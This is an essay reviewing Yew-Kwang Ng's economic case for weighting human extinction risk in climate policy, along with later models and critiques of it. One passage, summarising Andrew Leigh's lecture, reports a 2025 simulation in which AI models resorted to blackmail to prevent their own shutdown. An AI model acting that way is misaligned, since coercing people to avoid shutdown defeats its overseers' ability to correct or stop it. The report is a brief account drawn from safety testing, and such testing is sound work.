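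Ng added that the revenue would more than pay for the right amount of abatement. Suppose factories emit 100 tonnes, and the cost of removing a tonne rises steadily from almost nothing for the first to $50 for the fortieth. Removing 40 tonnes costs about $1,000, while a $50 tax on the other 60 raises $3,000. But if the tax falls only on the remaining emissions, the surplus disappears as they approach zero. If the cost keeps rising at the same rate, removing 90 tonnes costs about $5,060, and a tax of $112.50 on the last 10 raises only $1,125.

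The marginal cost also depends on how much pollution people have already removed, so governments need a target before they can set the tax. They could allow for extinction only when choosing that target, which again requires a difficult estimate of harm.

Ng defended pollution taxes against Ronald Coase, who in 1960 had compared unrestricted pollution with no pollution and found that either could be better. Ng replied that this is an argument only against a total ban. Some reduction is worthwhile even where a ban isn't, because the first reductions cost polluters almost nothing and spare society substantial harm. If governments use tradable permits instead of a tax, Ng thought it crucial that they give none away, because free permits reward polluters and encourage more pollution.

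Ng's argument applies to any extinction risk that people can reduce. He thought natural dangers such as asteroid impacts were rare enough to leave largely to later generations, apart from some monitoring and research. Among man-made risks, he worried most about nuclear war, artificial superintelligence and catastrophic climate change. He favoured working on climate before AI, partly because he expected emphasising climate risk to have mostly good side effects, while regulating AI prematurely could sacrifice large benefits.

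Ng ended the lecture with a choice between two growth rates. If environmental protection slows growth in income per person from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent a year, people 300 years from now will be nearly 65 times as rich as people today. Under business as usual, they would be 87 times as rich, but he warned that they might well never be born.

The slower path lowers these descendants' income by about a quarter but, under the utility function from the 2011 simulation, lowers their welfare by only about 0.4 per cent. Raising the chance of reaching year 300 by about 0.4 percentage points would make up that generation's loss, though people in the earlier and poorer centuries would lose more.

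At Ng's limit of 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of extinction from all causes over 300 years is about 3 per cent. The policy would therefore have to remove more than a tenth of the total risk, unless business as usual pushed the risk well above his limit. In the lecture he did not estimate how far above the limit business as usual would push the risk, or how much a given loss of growth would reduce it. Without those figures, his case supports stronger cuts but no particular level of spending.

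## How the argument has been used and challenged since 2016

Other economists have paid Ng's paper little attention, although research on global catastrophic risk has grown quickly. In March 2025 the index EconPapers listed no citations of *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*. The index is incomplete, so the true number is higher, but later writers on the same question often cite Ng's other papers or none of his work. Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, cite his 2011 paper for the principle that all lives count equally, whenever people live. They also report that studies of global catastrophic risk rose from about 10 in 2010 to about 150 in 2023.

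*Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with Ng for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Asked whether he had convinced other economists, Ng said they did not appreciate these papers enough. He said none had tried to rebut him, and he supposed that most had not given the problem enough attention. Outside economics, he mentioned that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had written to congratulate him on the 2016 paper and invited him to a conference.

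Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, also asked what share of world output should go to preventing climate change. Ng preferred to compare welfare and gave no figure, but said people should spend a lot, though perhaps not most of what they have. Wiblin suggested that very heavy spending might create other dangers if incomes fell. Ng agreed that spending too much could do so, but he thought the danger from a significant but not excessive increase was trivial.

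About a week before the interview, on 22 February 2018, Ng gave the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford. He published it in *Global Policy* the following year. He proposed two priorities for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The first was to lower the chance of extinction, and the second to reduce animal suffering.

In the lecture, Ng ranked climate change above artificial superintelligence. He accepted that an AI able to improve itself might quickly outstrip people, but he thought AI was "far from" being able to do so, and he doubted that a machine without feelings could want anything. This premise now looks much weaker. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discusses AI at length in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture. He counts faster AI-assisted research among the technology's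 dangerous capabilities and suggests closer scrutiny of systems that help to design their successors. He also describes a 2025 simulation in which an Anthropic model threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Most other leading models chose blackmail most of the time in the same scenario. Ng had told Wiblin that further study might change his mind about risks other than climate.

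### A climate model with extinction in it

The fullest test of Ng's reasoning came from economists who did not cite his work on extinction. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, used RESPONSE, a model of the climate and the economy in the same tradition as DICE. They set the yearly risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent, following the Stern Review, and let it rise by a fixed amount, b, for each degree of warming beyond 1°C:

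yearly extinction risk = 0.1% + b × (warming − 1°C)

They compared business as usual with cuts that hold warming to 3°C or 2°C. Nobody knows the value of b, so they tried values from zero to one percentage point per degree.

When Méjean and colleagues added up everyone's welfare, as Ng does, business as usual came out best if b was zero and η was 3 or more, because future people would be rich. With b at one in a million per degree, the 2°C path came out best at every η from 0.5 to 5. This matches Ng's position that a high discount rate on goods is compatible with strong emissions cuts for the sake of survival. With η at 2, Méjean and colleagues also removed all ordinary climate damage from the model, and the 3°C path still beat business as usual at every positive b they tried, down to one in ten million.

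Ng's lower δ would strengthen the result. With b at one in a million, keeping the world three degrees cooler for good adds about 3 years to humanity's expected future if the base risk δ is 0.1 per cent a year, and about 290 years if it is 0.01 per cent.

The result also depends on how welfare is added up. If society cares only about average welfare, extra generations have no value in themselves, and the 2°C path is preferred at every η only once b reaches a threshold between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

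Méjean and colleagues had to run their calculations over at least 10,000 years, until survival became very unlikely. Stopping earlier leaves out long-run benefits and can wrongly make business as usual look best. Ng had criticised analysts who stop after one or two centuries for the same reason. Doing nothing also comes out best in the model if b is enormous, above 0.5 per degree, because hardly anyone would live to benefit from emissions cuts. Ng had likewise warned that greater danger can weaken the case for action.

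The model cannot show that b is above zero. Méjean and colleagues assumed that warming raises the risk and worked out which policy follows.

Méjean and colleagues' review of earlier work shows that some models had made extinction risk depend on policy before Ng's 2016 paper. Maureen Cropper in 1976, and Clarke and Reed in 1994, had modelled pollution that could trigger an irreversible fall in consumption or welfare to zero, which Méjean and colleagues interpret as extinction. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber studied a similar risk from climate change in 2015. Ng had written in 2011 that recent discussion of climate change largely neglected catastrophes that threaten extinction, which is a fair description of the standard climate models.

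### Could climate change cause extinction?

In his lecture, Ng described several ways warming could reinforce itself. Melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, drier forests burn and release carbon, and warmer oceans may release methane from the sea floor. He also cited Sherwood and Huber, who found in 2010 that, with substantial warming, heat stress would make far more land uninhabitable than rising seas would. He thought extinction was very unlikely soon, and perhaps for a long time even under business as usual, but insisted that nobody could rule it out.

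He was less guarded in the interview, where he talked of chances of 10 or 20 per cent and said that some environmental scientists might think extinction almost certain without action in the next 50 years. He named no study that supports such figures. The mechanisms in his lecture could cause terrible damage, but even making large regions uninhabitable would fall far short of killing everyone.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that economics pays too little attention to the worst cases. According to Tseng and colleagues, Kemp's group also argued that weighing expected costs against expected benefits is not enough for catastrophic climate risk. A passage in *The Era of Global Risk* adds that many ecological threats look worse the more scientists learn about them. It relies mainly on how expert concern has changed across successive reports of the Intergovernmental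 Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The panel's five categories of concern include irreversible, large-scale changes but not extinction.

Warming could also contribute to extinction indirectly, for example by making nuclear war more likely. *Existential Change* warns against asking only whether climate change would make the Earth uninhabitable, because that is easier to answer than how much it adds to the overall risk. It also distinguishes human extinction from the collapse of global industrial society. Evidence for a high risk of collapse is therefore not evidence for an equally high risk of extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that existential risk usually covers both extinction and a collapse from which people never recover. Ng's argument could count such a collapse as a smaller loss of future welfare than extinction,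 since the survivors' welfare would remain.

Leigh reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points to AI and 3 to engineered pandemics, which leaves less than 4 for everything else, including nuclear war, climate change and unknown dangers. These are one person's judgements, but Ord gives climate change much less weight than Ng did.

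Even a small chance of extinction can justify a lot of spending, but how much depends on the size of that chance. Suppose again that a year of everyone's welfare is worth two years of world consumption, and that the expected future lasts 10,000 years. Removing a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction is then worth 20 years of consumption, more than almost any climate policy would cost. Removing a one-in-100,000 chance is worth only a fifth of a year's consumption, or 1 per cent of consumption a year for 20 years.

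Ng wrote that even a 0.005 per cent chance of excessive warming would be unacceptable because such warming could cause extinction. Preventing it would be worth a full year's consumption if it always caused extinction, but only a one-time payment of 1 per cent of a year's consumption if it did so one time in a hundred. His premise that extinction "cannot be ruled out" is true in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much to spend.

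### Thorstad's three mistakes

Even if climate policy lowers the risk of extinction, people may overestimate the value of lowering it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argued that many estimates mishandle cumulative risk, background risk and population.

Cumulative risk is the chance that a disaster ends humanity at some point in a long future. A policy that gets people through this century does nothing about the dangers of later centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.0005 per cent, about a twentieth of Ng's upper limit.

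Ng's formula avoids this mistake because it weights each future year by the chance of reaching it. He is less careful in his lecture, where he quotes estimates of 500 trillion future lives from Carl Sagan and 10,000 trillion from Nick Bostrom, and says these may be serious underestimates if people survive the next few centuries. With a hundred million births a year, a constant extinction risk of 0.01 per cent a year implies only about a trillion future lives. The larger figures require a much lower risk, a much bigger population, or both.

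Ng allowed for background risk, but population decline is a bigger problem for his argument. He expected population and happiness to grow, at least for a time. His 1991 formula also covers the case where total welfare shrinks. If the population falls by 0.1 per cent a year and welfare per person stays the same, the future at Ng's rate is worth only about 909 years of present welfare instead of 10,000.

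The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* defends a long expected future against such doubts by giving equal credence to Stern's and Ng's rates. The combined rate is closer to Ng's over some periods than over others. The table shows the average of the two chances of survival and the constant yearly risk that would produce it.

| Period | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 0.01% | Average survival | Equivalent yearly risk |
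|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90.5% | 99.0% | 94.7% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 90.5% | 63.6% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 0.017% |
| 100,000 years | near zero | 0.0045% | 0.0023% | 0.011% |

Over a century, the equivalent rate is close to the simple average of 0.055 per cent. Over longer periods it falls towards Ng's figure, because humanity has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years if the higher rate is correct. Nearly all of the 18.4 per cent chance of lasting that long comes from the possibility that Ng is right.

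Uncertainty about the extinction rate helps Ng's argument if a policy removes a fixed amount of risk. Lowering the chance of extinction once by one percentage point adds 10 years to the expected future at Stern's rate and 100 at Ng's, or 55 on average. The uncertainty makes no difference if a policy cuts all extinction risk by a tenth for one century because, as Thorstad had shown, such a policy is worth the same at any starting rate.

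Averaging also gives a lot of influence to optimistic guesses. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the yearly risk is only 0.00005 per cent, which would fit a species lifespan of 2 million years. This alone adds 20,000 years to the expected future, several times the 5,500 years that come from averaging Stern's and Ng's rates. The result then depends mainly on how much probability is given to the most optimistic estimate.

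### Do smaller catastrophes have lasting effects?

Ng treats extinction as a special case because nobody can recover from it. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) cite his 2016 paper as an example of what they call the long-run argument and question whether extinction is so different. A version of their paper appeared in the book *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

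Alexandrie and Eden start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between these two was greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe, because survivors could continue human history for perhaps a billion years. His reasoning assumes that the population would eventually recover. Recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, and they examine three models of that choice.

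In one model, social norms determine family size. If a catastrophe kills half the population, the survivors still have families of the usual size, so the population remains half as large as it would have been without the catastrophe.

The Malthusian model assumes that natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. This is the only one of the three models that clearly supports recovery, but it fits modern experience badly because birth rates have fallen as people have become richer and are now below replacement in many high- and middle-income countries. Alexandrie and Eden accept that Malthusian limits could return, either because people inherit a tendency to have more children or because AI drives growth until energy or land runs short.

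In the third model, from Gary Becker and Robert Barro, parents value children and pay to raise them. After a catastrophe that leaves machines and buildings intact, each worker has more capital, so wages rise. Higher incomes let people afford more children, but higher wages also mean that people lose more income when they take time away from work. With standard values for the model, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 per cent. Larger losses grow over time, and the amplification is greatest when the initial loss is about 35 per cent. Alexandrie and Eden treat this only as evidence that such amplification is possible.

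Destroying capital changes the outcome. If a war kills half the people and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, people have no new economic reason to change the size of their families, and the population remains at half its prewar size.

To compare policies, Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care mainly about people alive today, and spend on each danger until the last dollar does equal good for them. The long-run value of an extra dollar is then proportional to this ratio:

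share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

Extinction has a ratio of 1. A catastrophe that kills half the population has a ratio near zero if the population soon recovers, and 1 if it stays at half permanently. In the second case, an extra dollar spent against the smaller catastrophe does as much long-run good as one spent against extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden give the example of a programme that provides malaria nets. Saving a life this way costs about $5,000, and another $40,000 gives the person an average share of the world's capital. If the Barro–Becker model holds forever and the future contains 10^24 lives, spending $100 on this programme adds about 275 billion lives. That is roughly a thousand times an earlier estimate by Greaves and MacAskill for $100 spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden don't take the number literally, and they concede that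 future technology could change how people reproduce.

Their challenge barely weakens Ng's case for climate policy. Ng compared emission cuts with the consumption people would give up, so he did not need to show that the cuts do more good than every other cause. If smaller climate disasters also reduce the population permanently, the cuts are worth more than in his 2011 simulation, which left out such disasters. Alexandrie and Eden expect climate change to destroy natural resources as well as lives, and a permanent loss of farmland could keep the population down even in the Malthusian model.

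The challenge is more serious for anyone who ranks extinction above all other dangers. But the ratio applies only if governments already balance these dangers well for people alive today. If they neglect extinction even when judged by the interests of people alive today, an extra dollar spent on preventing it does more good than the ratio implies.

### The case without future generations

Charles Jones's work suggests that governments may be neglecting extinction risk by that standard. In 2025 he asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI ends humanity. Leigh reports that some versions of Jones's model support spending 1 per cent of GDP every year even if future generations are given no weight. In his main version for purely selfish people, the figure is more than 8 per cent.

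Jones, like Ng, starts from what people will pay for their own safety. According to Leigh, Jones argued that if spending about 4 per cent of GDP to limit deaths from COVID made sense, large spending to prevent extinction is not fanciful.

The same reasoning supports climate policy much less strongly, because it covers only dangers that people alive today might face, and Ng thought warming was very unlikely to cause extinction soon. Most of the welfare he wanted to protect belongs to people not yet born, so, unlike Jones, he cannot leave them out.

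Several points in Leigh's lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026 resemble Ng's. He complains that economists have largely neglected extinction. He accepts discount rates of 3 to 5 per cent for income but not for the survival of later generations, and observes that at a 5 per cent rate Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today.

Leigh does not cite Ng. He cites Tseng and colleagues, who cite Ng's 2011 paper, and he thanks Wiblin for comments on a draft, but neither connection shows that Ng influenced him. Leigh cites his own 2021 book for the Columbus example.

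Leigh also focused on different dangers, using superintelligence and bioterrorism as his two case studies. He argued that even late action can save people from many environmental harms, but that abrupt catastrophes may leave no time to respond. Ng was less confident that climate change would allow a late response. He told Wiblin that people might have only a few decades to act before a tipping point, after which protection could come too late.
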